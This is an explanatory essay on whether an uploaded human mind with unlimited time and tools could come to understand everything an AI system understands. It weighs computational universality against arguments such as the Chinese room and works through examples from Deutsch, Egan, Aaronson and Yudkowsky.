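# Could an uploaded human with unlimited time and tools come to understand everything an AI system understands?

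## What exactly is being asked?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the human mind can come to understand everything there is to understand. Artificial intelligence makes the question more specific, since an AI system might understand things that no person does. People usually answer by pointing to practical limits. A human life is short, attention fails, and a machine that works millions of times faster will be ahead, whatever the human mind could understand in principle. A thought experiment removes these practical limits to see whether any others remain.

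In this thought experiment, engineers copy the brain of a healthy, motivated person in enough detail that the same mind goes on living as a program on a computer. The person is called an upload, and the copying is called whole brain emulation. The upload gets as much time, memory and outside equipment as they want, and tries to understand everything an AI system understands. The question is whether they would eventually succeed or reach a point past which no amount of effort helps.

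### What the conditions grant

Emulating a brain is more demanding than simulating one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as something that gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the brain's own internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. So the upload thinks as the original person thought, for the same reasons, and starts with the same abilities and limits.

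Researchers have built basic models of nearly all the neurons in only two animals, a worm and the fruit fly, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to single synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The thought experiment assumes that a whole human brain has been emulated and that the upload is conscious and still the same person. The 2025 survey does not address those last two assumptions.

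Health means that the copy does not wear out. This is a large assumption, because no human brain has run for much more than 120 years and nobody knows what ten thousand years of memories would do to one. Motivation matters because most people who do not understand quantum field theory have never tried to, so their ignorance is no evidence about what they could learn. Unlimited time means subjective time, or time as the upload experiences it. An upload that runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain can study for a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

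The tools are anything the upload wants to use outside the emulated brain, such as notebooks of any size, databases, calculators and custom programs. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a route to better minds in which people scan a brain, load the result into a computer and then, as a separate step, enhance it. The question here excludes enhancement, because an upload who could rewrite their own brain at will might replace it bit by bit with a copy of the AI, and the answer would be yes for a reason that has nothing to do with human minds. A notebook is clearly a tool and a doubled cortex is clearly an enhancement, but a memory aid that feeds directly into the emulated neurons could count as either.

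There is usually an unstated condition that the upload can examine the AI's results and, if the AI cooperates, ask it questions. Without this access, the upload would have to rediscover everything alone, which would be a test of discovery rather than understanding.

### Understanding, and three things that resemble it

The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The standard proof has two steps. First, the claim is true for *n* = 1, because 1 = 1². Second, if it is true for some number *k*, it is also true for *k* + 1, because the next odd number is 2*k* + 1, and *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)². Together, these steps prove the claim for every *n*.

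A student can check each line of the proof, find no mistake, and still have no idea why odd numbers are related to squares. That student is following the proof, which means checking or carrying out each step correctly, with or without understanding the whole. A simple computer program can do this too.

Then a teacher draws a square of *k* by *k* dots and adds a border along two of its sides: *k* dots up the side, *k* along the top and one in the corner. The border has 2*k* + 1 dots, so the student can see why adding the next odd number always makes the next square. The student can also work out that if the sum starts at 3 instead of 1, the first dot is missing and the total is always one short of a square. The same idea works for cubes, where the border has three faces, three edges and a corner, so the running totals of 1, 7, 19 and 37 must be cubes. Understanding means grasping why something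 holds well enough to explain it, answer what-if questions about it and use it in new cases.

Predicting a result requires less than understanding it. Someone who has seen only the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16 can guess that 25 comes next without a proof or a picture. Discovering the rule requires something different, since a student who understands it perfectly well might never have found it alone.

The definition of understanding should not require an upload to predict what an AI system will do. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Weaker players therefore cannot predict its moves exactly, but many of them can work out afterwards why a move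 was good. Similarly, an upload might fail to foresee an AI's ideas and still understand each one once it is presented.

Understanding something does not always require following each step, either. A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a person can understand some things "without actually computing" them, by fitting them into a picture of the world. The dots are an example, since a person can see why the first million odd numbers total a million squared without adding them up.

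To match the AI's understanding of a result, the upload must be able to explain it, vary it and use it about as well as the AI can. Knowing the gist is not enough. Many people can give the gist of general relativity (mass bends space and time) but cannot answer any what-if questions about it.

### Not yet knowing and being unable to know

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has an example that both sides of the dispute can use. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would recognise that running water from a nearby river over its surfaces was a sensible solution. According to Arbital, if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation or a demonstration, they would not recognise it as a good solution, because they lack the further facts that make it one. They do not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, or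 that an electric current can drive a compressor. Copying the drawing exactly would not help them understand it.

Yudkowsky's point is about strategy. An agent that knows facts its opponents do not know can win by means they would not recognise even if they saw them in advance. The example also bears on the question about the upload. The medieval householder does not understand the air conditioner because they lack information and some concepts that build on it, but there is no reason to think they could not learn. People of the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, and a patient teacher could take a willing pupil from steam and bellows to compressors in a matter of months.

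So the example is weak evidence for any permanent limit. It does show that a person's bafflement proves little, because it feels the same whether a few months of lessons would cure it or nothing would. A chimpanzee looking at the same sketch is also baffled, and lessons would very probably not help it. The dispute is over whether an upload trying to understand a very advanced AI would be more like the person who could learn or the chimpanzee.

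### Matching each thing, and catching up

"Everything an AI system understands" can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, which this report calls eventual matching, for each thing the AI understands, the human later comes to understand it too. On the stronger reading, called catching up, at some moment the human understands everything the AI understands at that moment.

Whether the two come apart depends on whether the AI is still growing. Suppose that it is frozen, with a finite stock of things it understands, and that the upload forgets nothing. Then eventual matching brings catching up with it, since the upload only has to wait for the last item on the list. (An upload who forgets old items while learning new ones could match every item in turn and never have them all at once.)

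Now suppose the AI masters one new theory every year and the upload needs two years for each. The upload is 50 theories behind after a century and 500 behind after a millennium. It never catches up, but it eventually matches the AI on every theory, mastering number 700 in the year 1400, for instance. If the upload ran three times as fast, it would master each theory in eight months of calendar time, before the next one arrived. This changes only the upload's clock speed, so falling behind in this way isn't evidence of a limit on what humans can understand.

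The growing AI is the more realistic case, because nobody will stop the AI's development while the upload studies. Its growth makes little difference to eventual matching, as long as the upload can learn each new item. Eventual matching is the question that bears on the capacity of human minds, since catching up depends partly on the relative speed of the two machines.

### Hard plateaus and slow progress

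A learner whose progress slows down may have reached a hard plateau, which is a level of understanding that no further time, effort or tools would raise. Or the learner may only face diminishing returns, where progress keeps getting slower but eventually reaches any given level.

A learner with a ceiling is easy to confuse with one whose progress only slows down. A simplified calculation, which treats understanding as levels that can be added up, shows why. One learner gains 1 level in the first decade, ½ in the second, ¼ in the third, and half the previous gain in each later decade. The total never passes 2, so this learner can never reach anything above level 2. Another learner gains 1 level, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on. This total eventually passes every number, although it takes about 124,000 years to pass 10. After three decades the first learner is at 1.75 and the second at 1.83,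 and an observer could not tell from those figures which of them has a ceiling.

The difference has no practical importance for anyone with a normal lifespan, but it is decisive in the thought experiment, because an upload with unlimited subjective time can take 124,000 years. So the flattening of ordinary human learning curves, though real, settles very little by itself.

### Speed and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several ways a mind could surpass the human one in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence could do what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares this gap in quality to the one between humans and other animals,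 and to the one between people with and without a particular cognitive ability.

An upload with unlimited subjective time has every advantage that speed could give. The question is therefore whether a speed superintelligence with a human mind could understand everything a quality superintelligence understands. Bostrom thinks each kind could eventually lead to the other, so their "indirect reach" is the same. That does not answer the question, because a fast human mind might accomplish a task by building a better mind to do it, without coming to understand what the better mind understands.

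Speed and quality may also be less separate than their names suggest. One argument in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* is that a limit on quantity, such as how much a mind can hold, also limits which theories it can entertain, and so is in effect a limit on quality. If so, the answer depends largely on whether external storage would let a person entertain theories too large to hold in mind.

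### Turing machines

The best-known argument that the upload would succeed starts from an imaginary machine that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. It needs only two rules to add one to a binary number, starting from the rightmost digit. If the square holds a 1, the machine writes 0 and moves one square left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, the machine writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the 0 before them to 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve).

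Turing also showed that there is a universal machine. Its rules never change, but its tape can hold any other machine's rules and input, and it follows those rules step by step. Given enough time and tape, it can run any program that any computer can run, an ability called computational universality. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper has this ability too, and so does the upload.

### The main answers

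The physicist David Deutsch answers yes, because he holds that people can create and grasp any explanation that any being can, a claim called explanatory universality. The novelist Greg Egan and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also answer yes, arguing that once a mind can run any program, it differs from a greater mind only in speed and memory. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human ways of forming concepts can probably never reach the truth about some problems, a limit called cognitive closure. Yudkowsky objects to the argument from universality, saying that a person could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program by hand without understanding any of its thoughts.

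## Does the fact that a person can run any program settle the question?

Egan, Deutsch and Aaronson all argue from computational universality. Their arguments share four steps:

1. A person with enough time and paper can run any program that any computer can run.
2. An AI system is a program running on a computer.
3. A person can therefore run the AI's program, though far more slowly.
4. Anyone who can run the program can come to understand whatever the AI understands.

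Turing's work supports the conclusion that a person can run the AI's program, but no theorem shows that a person who can run it can also understand what the AI understands. Egan, Deutsch and Aaronson each make that inference for their own reasons and with different degrees of confidence.

### Patience and a large notebook

Egan gave his version in a magazine interview, *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). The interviewer had asked how science since Copernicus has undermined the idea that humans are special. Egan thinks this process has a limit, because people have mastered abstract reasoning, which puts them on an equal footing with any other being that has done so.

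He compares minds to two of his own computers. He says his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga floppy held 880 kilobytes, so one gigabyte of the iMac's memory would fill about 1,200 of them. The Amiga would load a disk, do a little of the calculation, save the result and wait for the next disk. The job might take years, but the Amiga could do every step.

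Egan makes one exception, for responding to outside events in real time. An Amiga could not land an aircraft with the iMac's software, because the aircraft would crash during a disk swap. This exception rules out a live debate between the upload and a fast AI, but not studying a written theory, which the upload can read at its own pace.

Egan suspects that aliens a billion years older than humanity would reason with the same general-purpose tools as we do, though they might think faster or know more facts. If so, people with patience and "a very large notebook" could come to understand whatever the aliens told them. Egan is right to use the word "suspect", because although Turing proved that one machine can run another's software, nobody has proved that all minds capable of abstract reasoning share one set of tools.

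Egan's point is that universality comes from being able to follow any written rules. A reader of the *Interview with Greg Egan* missed this when objecting that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. Earthworms cannot follow written rules. An immortal dog trained to follow rules would be a harder case.

### Speed, memory and special hardware

In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AI systems to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch first argued that a human brain can run any program, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory. He said people can raise both to the level of any other being, because they can use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, but the upload in this thought experiment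 has both by assumption.

An opponent might reply that some concepts need a special brain organ that aliens or AI systems have and people lack. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects something similar, and compares people to chimpanzees. Deutsch answers that any such organ is a computer. It receives signals through neurons, sends out other signals and changes the levels of certain chemicals. A device that computed the same outputs from the same inputs would do the same job. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain needed for love, and says that this person could love once they had such a device.

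This is a good argument about what engineers could build, but fitting the device would enhance the upload, and the question excludes enhancements. The upload would have to run the device as a separate program, outside the emulated brain, and read its results. In Deutsch's own example that would not be enough, because a person would not fall in love by working out on paper which signals the missing organ would send. Concepts may differ from feelings here, since people do learn mathematics from paper, but showing that would need a separate argument.

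### A ceiling on what machines can compute

In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that he had trouble with the idea that future AI systems would be as far beyond human comprehension as humans are beyond a dog's. He based this doubt on a comparison between two kinds of machine.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether every opening bracket in a line has a matching closing bracket. It must keep track of how many brackets are open. There are eleven possible counts from zero to ten, so at least two of them must put the machine in the same state. It then can't distinguish those two counts and will give the wrong answer for some line. A Turing machine doesn't have this problem because it can keep the count on its tape, which is unlimited.

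According to Aaronson, computer scientists know that above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and that these machines differ only in speed. So no further kind of machine surpasses Turing machines in the way that they surpass finite automata. This is roughly the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. If minds are like this too, people could still understand a history made by much faster minds by playing it back "in extreme slow motion".

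Four years later, Aaronson turned the idea into a conjecture in a comment on his blog. He proposed that for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is a constant *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if the AI ran *k* times slower. He called this a strong guess and noted that Deutsch argues for something similar. But in an interview with Filan (2023), he said he saw no reason to believe that the human brain is the limit of the intelligence that physics allows, since mundane things such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal have constrained it.

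Aaronson added that *k* might be around 10²⁰. At that rate, a person would need 10²⁰ seconds to follow one second of the AI's thought, which is about 3 trillion years, or some 230 times the age of the universe. An upload running a million times faster than a biological brain would finish in 3 million calendar years but would still experience all 3 trillion, and nobody knows whether a mind could keep one thought in mind for that long. However, understanding a result does not require replaying every step that led to it, so a learner might need far less time if the AI's thought has a short explanation.

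A slowdown by a constant factor, however large, is the mild kind. If the AI thinks for twice as long, the person needs twice as long to follow. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that computer scientists worry more about how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A number that doubles with each added unit of size exceeds 10²⁰ by the 67th unit. He writes that such gaps are so vast that one has to treat them as differences in quality, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

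Whether *k* stays constant depends on the AI's memory. Suppose that a person keeps a copy of that memory in a notebook of a million pages and turns one page a second. The next step of the program might need a page at the far end, so finding it takes at most a million seconds, or about 12 days. This limit holds for every step, so some constant *k* exists. If the AI keeps adding memory, the notebook gets longer and so does the wait, and no single *k* covers the AI's whole future. The upload would still complete each step eventually. (An AI on a quantum computer could be exponentially slower to run by hand, but the upload may use a quantum computer as a tool.)

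### The notebook is part of the machine

According to the physics that Aaronson cites, a limited space can hold only a limited amount of information, so a brain on its own can be in only a finite number of states. It is an enormous finite automaton, and like the ten-state machine it must eventually lose count. Most people would soon lose track if they had to check a line of mixed round and square brackets in their heads.

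The same person can run any program if they have unlimited paper to serve as the tape. Without it, they belong to the weaker group in Aaronson's comparison, along with the machines that cannot match brackets.

Since the thought experiment grants unlimited tools, the upload can still run the AI's program. But the person can run any program only together with the notebook, and the question is about what the person understands. If the AI's thought fills a million pages and the person reads one page at a time, the person never has more than a page of it in mind, even though the notebook contains the whole thought. Harald Striepe, another reader of the *Interview with Greg Egan*, objected along these lines, writing that conscious understanding requires modelling many things at once, which is different from carrying out a single stream of tasks.

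### Limits that bind people and AI systems alike

Universality settles part of the question, because an AI system and a person with a notebook face the same outer limits on what they can compute. Some apparent human failings are therefore not evidence of a gap between them.

One of these limits is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. This is known as the halting problem. Suppose that a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then runs for ever if H's output is that D stops, and stops if H's output is that D runs for ever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Similarly, as Aaronson recounts, no mechanical procedure can sort all mathematical statements by whether a given set of axioms proves them, disproves them or leaves them open. An AI may still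 settle individual cases that no person has settled, but it cannot have a general method that people lack.

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Deutsch's example, in his conversation with Patel, is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 25 cities there are about 3 × 10²³ possible routes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about ten million years. Cleverer methods can handle far more cities, but nobody knows one that stays fast in every case.

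The logician Kurt Gödel described a similar problem in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. To find out whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols, a computer can try every string of that length. According to Aaronson, for *n* = 1,000 in binary code this means 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰¹. In his 2012 comment, Aaronson estimates that no AI could ever have more than about 10¹²² qubits, the basic units of quantum information, or perform more than about 10⁴³ operations a second on each. Even if each operation checked one string, the search would take about 10¹³⁶ seconds.

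Problems of this kind limit an AI at least as much as they limit the upload, who has unlimited time by assumption. The upload can also check the AI's answers, which can be much easier than finding them. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the two large prime factors of a 600-digit number, but anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying. Computer scientists call the class of problems that a fast method can solve P, and the class whose solutions a fast method can check NP. Nearly all of them assume that the two classes differ, although nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some answers will take an AI a very long time to find but the upload very little time to confirm. However, an upload who confirms an answer has only followed it, and may still not see why it is right.

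Chaotic systems are hard to predict for another reason. Small errors in measuring the starting point grow until they make the forecast useless. For example, suppose someone repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part each time. In binary, each doubling removes the first digit after the point. Someone who knows only the first 50 binary digits of the starting number will know nothing about the value after 50 steps. A measurement a thousand times more precise adds about ten digits, and so allows prediction for about ten more steps. A more intelligent mind with the same measurement could not predict any further. But a person can understand both the rule and why long forecasts fail.

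Some truths may also have no explanation for anyone to understand. A commenter in a forum thread, *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, gives the example of chess endgame databases, which record the best moves found by checking every possibility. Some wins take 50 moves, and human players can see no plan in them. The commenter thinks probably no mind could see one, because the result depends on the entire tree of possible moves. The billionth digit of pi may likewise have no explanation shorter than its calculation.

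It is hard to be sure of this in any particular case, because an AI might have concepts that explain an endgame people find baffling. One way to find out is to ask the AI what-if questions. If it can explain how the plan would change with a pawn one square further back, it has some understanding that the upload would need to match. An AI that can only look up the winning move understands no more than a person reading the same database.

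### Running any program and grasping any explanation

To match the AI, the upload needs both the ability to run any program and explanatory universality, the ability to grasp any explanation. Deutsch's own views imply that the first doesn't guarantee the second. He told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. Apes have less memory than people and lack some specialised modules, but he doesn't think people use either to the full. On this account, an ape's brain could support an understanding of quantum theory, though apes understand none of it. Understanding therefore depends on the program the brain is running, and Deutsch has to show that there is no limit to what the human program can understand.

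Another reader of the *Interview with Greg Egan* made a similar point with two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. They run on the same hardware, but Rybka is about 400 points stronger on the Elo rating scale. A player with that advantage can expect about 91 per cent of the points in a match.

Deutsch describes how the human program works in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He says that scientists see a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test the guesses, rather than extracting theories from data. One reason to think that this process has no limit is that nothing fixes in advance what people may guess. Any explanation that someone can write down is a finite string of symbols, so an upload with unlimited time could write down every possible one. With 2,000 characters to the page, drawn from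 26 letters and a space, the number of possible 400-page books is finite, though it has about 1.1 million digits. These books include the best 400-page account of anything that an AI understands.

The upload would also have to recognise the right book among all the nonsense and near misses, which requires the understanding that is in doubt. A cooperative AI could hand over the right book, but the upload would still have to understand it. So being able to generate every explanation does not show that people can understand every explanation.

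In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch himself only tentatively assumes that there are no levels of universality between an AI and a mind that can explain anything, and he allows that there might be several. He thinks people who believe in a permanent human limit need to give a good argument for it.

### Why people differ in what they learn

If every healthy person can grasp any explanation, we need to explain why people differ so much in how well they learn. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

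Deutsch said yes, if they wanted to and did what it takes. Severe brain damage is a limit of hardware, he said, but a difficulty that affects a quarter of the population is "definitely software". He compared it to learning a language. An acquaintance, Brett Hall, would like to speak Mandarin and has no brain defect that would prevent it, but will never want it enough to do the work. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak. Someone from a culture without much logic or physics would have to learn far more than a language before quantum computing made sense, but Deutsch thought they could learn that too.

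Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in separate families correlate at about 0.8, which he said is as high as the correlation between one person's scores on different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that some unnoticed trait shared by twins might affect how adults treat them as small children. Patel objected that researchers have not found any such trait, and Deutsch gave no evidence for one, so Patel had the stronger argument here. But the twin studies compare people's scores after ordinary lives, so they don't show how much anyone could understand after a thousand years of study.

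Even if the difference is only in software, the upload may not be able to overcome it by learning. Deutsch accepts that software can be partly genetic, although he does not think this makes it permanent. He also says that wanting to learn is not enough if a person's existing software is not "conceptually ready". An engineer can replace a computer's software from outside, but an upload who remains an unenhanced human has to change their own by learning, so each new idea must be within reach of someone who has only the earlier ones. Universality guarantees that the upload's hardware could run the AI's program, but not that a course of learning leads from the upload's present mind to an understanding of the AI's.

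Aaronson avoids this dispute by restricting his conjecture to a "reasonably-intelligent human". But if less intelligent people could not understand the AI no matter how slowly it ran, then minds differ in some way that extra time does not fix, and an AI might differ from the most intelligent people in the same way.

### Whether present AI systems create explanations

*Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, presents an earlier talk by Deutsch on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine capable of every type of thinking that people can do. He argued that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, and that an AGI would be a person.

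Deutsch discussed the subject with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it…* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be a definitive test. The same article questions whether a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at a wide range of other subjects.

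The Decoder reports that Deutsch thinks nobody can test for AGI the way engineers test software. In his view, we know that people are general intelligences because they have a story of their own, and human thinking is mainly choosing motivations rather than turning prompts into output. By his standard, a language model that works on whatever its user asks is not yet thinking as people do, however good its answers are. He also discusses how understanding differs from pattern matching in Sana's podcast *David Deutsch*.

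This gives Deutsch a reply whether or not AI systems come to think in his sense. If a system only turns prompts into output, it has no explanations of its own that the upload could fail to grasp. If it does create explanations, it is a person, with the same range of understanding as any other person. But a system might also find a good explanation for a problem that somebody else chose, and the upload would still have to learn that explanation.

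## Is carrying out every step the same as understanding?

In online discussions, critics of Egan and Aaronson have used the example of a dog to test whether running an AI's program implies understanding what the AI understands.

### The dog and the linear algebra student

Suppose a dog lives for ever and a trainer teaches it to follow the rules of a universal Turing machine. Some universal machines have only about two dozen rules, so the dog has little to learn. It walks along an endless row of squares, looks at the coloured token on each one, swaps it if the rules require and moves one square left or right. The trainer lays out tokens that encode Mathematica (a program that does calculus) and a request for the derivative of *x*³. After a very long time the tokens spell out 3*x*², and the dog has carried out every step correctly without knowing anything about rates of change.

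The dog can run a calculus program without understanding calculus, so running a program is not enough for understanding what it works out. Aaronson's conjecture that a person could understand a slowed-down AI may still be true, because people might have something that dogs lack. One of the critics also allowed for this, and did not assume that Aaronson was making a claim that the dog example would refute.

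Egan's defenders can say that dogs lack abstract reasoning, and that his claim covers only beings that have mastered it. On this view, dogs do not comprehend anything in the relevant sense, while people do. That difference does not show whether there is a further gap between people and some more capable being.

Critics have answered that a teacher could train some people to carry out the steps of a universal machine but could not teach them linear algebra. Linear algebra deals with lists of numbers and the grids of numbers, called matrices, that transform them. Take the matrix with 0 and −1 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row, and apply it to the point (3, 1). The top row gives 0 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = −1 and the bottom row gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, so the new point is (−1, 3). Anyone who can multiply and add can do this. Someone who knows linear algebra also sees that the matrix rotates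 the whole plane by a quarter turn, so applying it four times returns every point to where it started. Someone who can only follow the steps can confirm this for (3, 1) but cannot even ask whether it holds for every point.

This example is closer to the upload's situation than the dog is, but its factual premise is weaker. Teachers fail to teach some pupils linear algebra in courses that last a few months, but nobody has spent a thousand years teaching it to a healthy pupil who wanted only to learn it. The dog example makes the logical point without such a premise. So does the example of a chimpanzee that simulates a human brain with unlimited paper, because it would write down every step of a person's thoughts without having any of them.

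### Table legs and Rubik's Cubes

In Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an uploaded man named Peer studies the brain for 67 years, until he is satisfied that he fully understands the nature of consciousness. Later he takes up woodwork and carves 162,329 table legs. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) objects that the last leg taught Peer nothing he had not learned from the others. An upload who runs an AI by hand is in much the same position, because they apply a short list of rules trillions of times and knew all the rules before they began.

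Yudkowsky also disagrees with Egan in this post. As best he can tell, a mind cannot have certain insights unless its brain is large enough and has the right design. He thinks that human brains are not the maximum in this respect and that there should be no maximum. He says Egan seems to believe the reverse. He does not argue for his view in the post, and says the topic is too deep to cover there.

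Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube as a comparison. People working on one for the first time can learn some general ideas from it, such as the operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves nearly everything else in place. He would bet against anyone training a chimpanzee to solve the Cube, and even more heavily against the chimpanzee understanding operators. He contrasts this with the easier obstacle of insights that depend on earlier ones. For example, it is easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, after solving a Cube. Unlimited time removes that obstacle, since the upload can learn things in the right order, but it would not remove a limit set by the size or design of the brain, if there is one.

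The Cube also shows how following steps differs from understanding. As a boy, Yudkowsky spent months on one without solving it. Then he applied the sequences from a library book and discovered that somebody had taken his Cube apart and put it back together in an unsolvable position. A person who knows only the book's sequences could keep applying them to such a Cube forever, but someone who understands the Cube can see why some positions are unsolvable. For example, each turn of a face flips either four edge pieces or none, so the number of flipped edges is always even, and a Cube with exactly one flipped edge cannot be solved.

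A reader who commented on *Complex Novelty* was somewhere between these two people. He could solve an ordinary Cube, but on one with pictures he sometimes finished with a centre square upside down. His only remedy was to scramble it and start again, three or four times if necessary. He asked whether this meant he knew how to solve a picture cube. By this report's definition, he could solve it without fully understanding it, because he could not say why the square came out wrong or how to put it right.

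### The Chinese room

The best-known case of someone running a program without understanding is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* presents a version in which people slide questions in Chinese under a closed door, and a computer on the other side slides back perfectly fluent replies. Then a person who knows only English takes the computer's place and follows English instructions that reproduce the program. An instruction might be to find a character of a certain shape in a list and copy out the character next to it. The replies are as fluent as before, but the person does not know what any of them mean.

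Searle extended this argument to computers, according to *Searle's Inside Man*, a blog post that adapts its account from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. He reasoned that a computer has nothing the man lacks, so if the man does not understand Chinese just by running the program, no digital computer does either.

The thought experiment about the upload assumes that the upload and the AI, both programs, understand things. Searle concludes that no program understands anything just by running, so anyone who agrees with him should reject the question. But his observation that the man runs the whole program without understanding Chinese does not depend on that conclusion, and that observation is what matters for an upload who runs an AI by hand.

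Many philosophers agree that the man does not understand Chinese but reject the conclusion drawn from this. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rulebook, the lists of characters and the scratch paper. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person can understand a sentence although no single neuron in their brain does.

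Applied to the upload, the systems reply means that the AI's understanding would belong to the upload, the notebooks and the copied program together. The upload's part would be to carry out the steps. A critic of Egan has made this point against his claim that "we" could come to grips with whatever the aliens told us. Even if a human spent billions of years emulating a superintelligence step by step, the understanding would belong to the Chinese room, and the human would still be a clerk inside it. Egan's "we" therefore shifts from meaning people to meaning people plus a notebook that contains another mind.

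Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and all the lists, does the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The man still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system does not understand it either, since everything in the system is now in the man.

Defenders of the systems reply say that two minds would then be running in one head, a second mind that understands Chinese and the man's own, which does not. Suppose somebody asks the man in English for his favourite food and he says bread. If they ask in Chinese, he follows the rules and writes characters that mean noodles, without knowing that he has written about food. The two sets of answers describe different tastes and perhaps different memories, as if they came from two people. Searle found this view implausible because the man connects the English word "hamburger" with hamburgers,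 whereas the memorised rules connect shapes only with other shapes.

With enough memory, the upload could try the same thing by memorising the AI's program and all its stored data, then running the program in their head. If the defenders of the systems reply are right, the AI would then be thinking inside the upload's mind as it used to think inside a data centre, and the upload would understand its thoughts no better than the data centre did. This is easier to accept because the upload would be doing for the AI what a processor already does for the upload. That processor carries out every step of the upload's thoughts, but few people would say that it understands why the odd numbers add up to squares, as the upload does.

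Searle and his critics disagree about whether anything in the room understands Chinese, but they agree that the man does not. Neither position supports the idea that a person can gain understanding by running a program.

### Whose understanding is it?

Anyone who argues from universality to understanding must decide whether the whole system's understanding counts as the human's. If it does, the upload understands everything the AI understands, but the immortal dog also understands all of it, including calculus, once it has enough tokens. If it doesn't, universality means the upload can carry out every step the AI does, but leaves open whether they will understand any of it.

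The human knows things about the task that the dog doesn't, such as what a program is and that this one belongs to an AI working on a proof. The dog is working only for a biscuit. Some people would accept the first option but exclude the dog because of this difference. But a person can know such things about a task without understanding its content. Somebody who copies out a letter in Hungarian may know that it is a love letter, who wrote it and why, and still be unable to read a word of it.

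Others appeal to the extended mind, the idea that a notebook used in the right way is part of a person's mind. This would help only if using it in the right way took more than turning pages according to rules, since a dog can do that. In the plausible examples, people can apply what is in the notebook to their own questions and plans. An upload who could do that with the AI's thoughts would already understand them to a fair degree, so counting the notebook as part of the upload's mind would not explain how the upload came to understand them.

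This leaves the second option, in which running the program gives the upload a complete record of what the AI did but no understanding of it. Unlike the dog, the upload can study that record.

### Studying the record

The slow way to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 is to add them one at a time. This takes 99 additions, with running totals of 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, up to 5,050. A dog trained to operate the universal machine could do it. A person who looks at the list may notice that 1 and 100 add up to 101, that 2 and 99 do as well, and that the whole list makes 50 such pairs, so the total must be 50 × 101, or 5,050. This person can also say at once that the numbers up to 1,000 add up to 500 × 1,001, or 500,500, and that the even numbers up to 200 add up to twice 5,050. Someone who knows only the slow way has to start adding again to answer the same questions.

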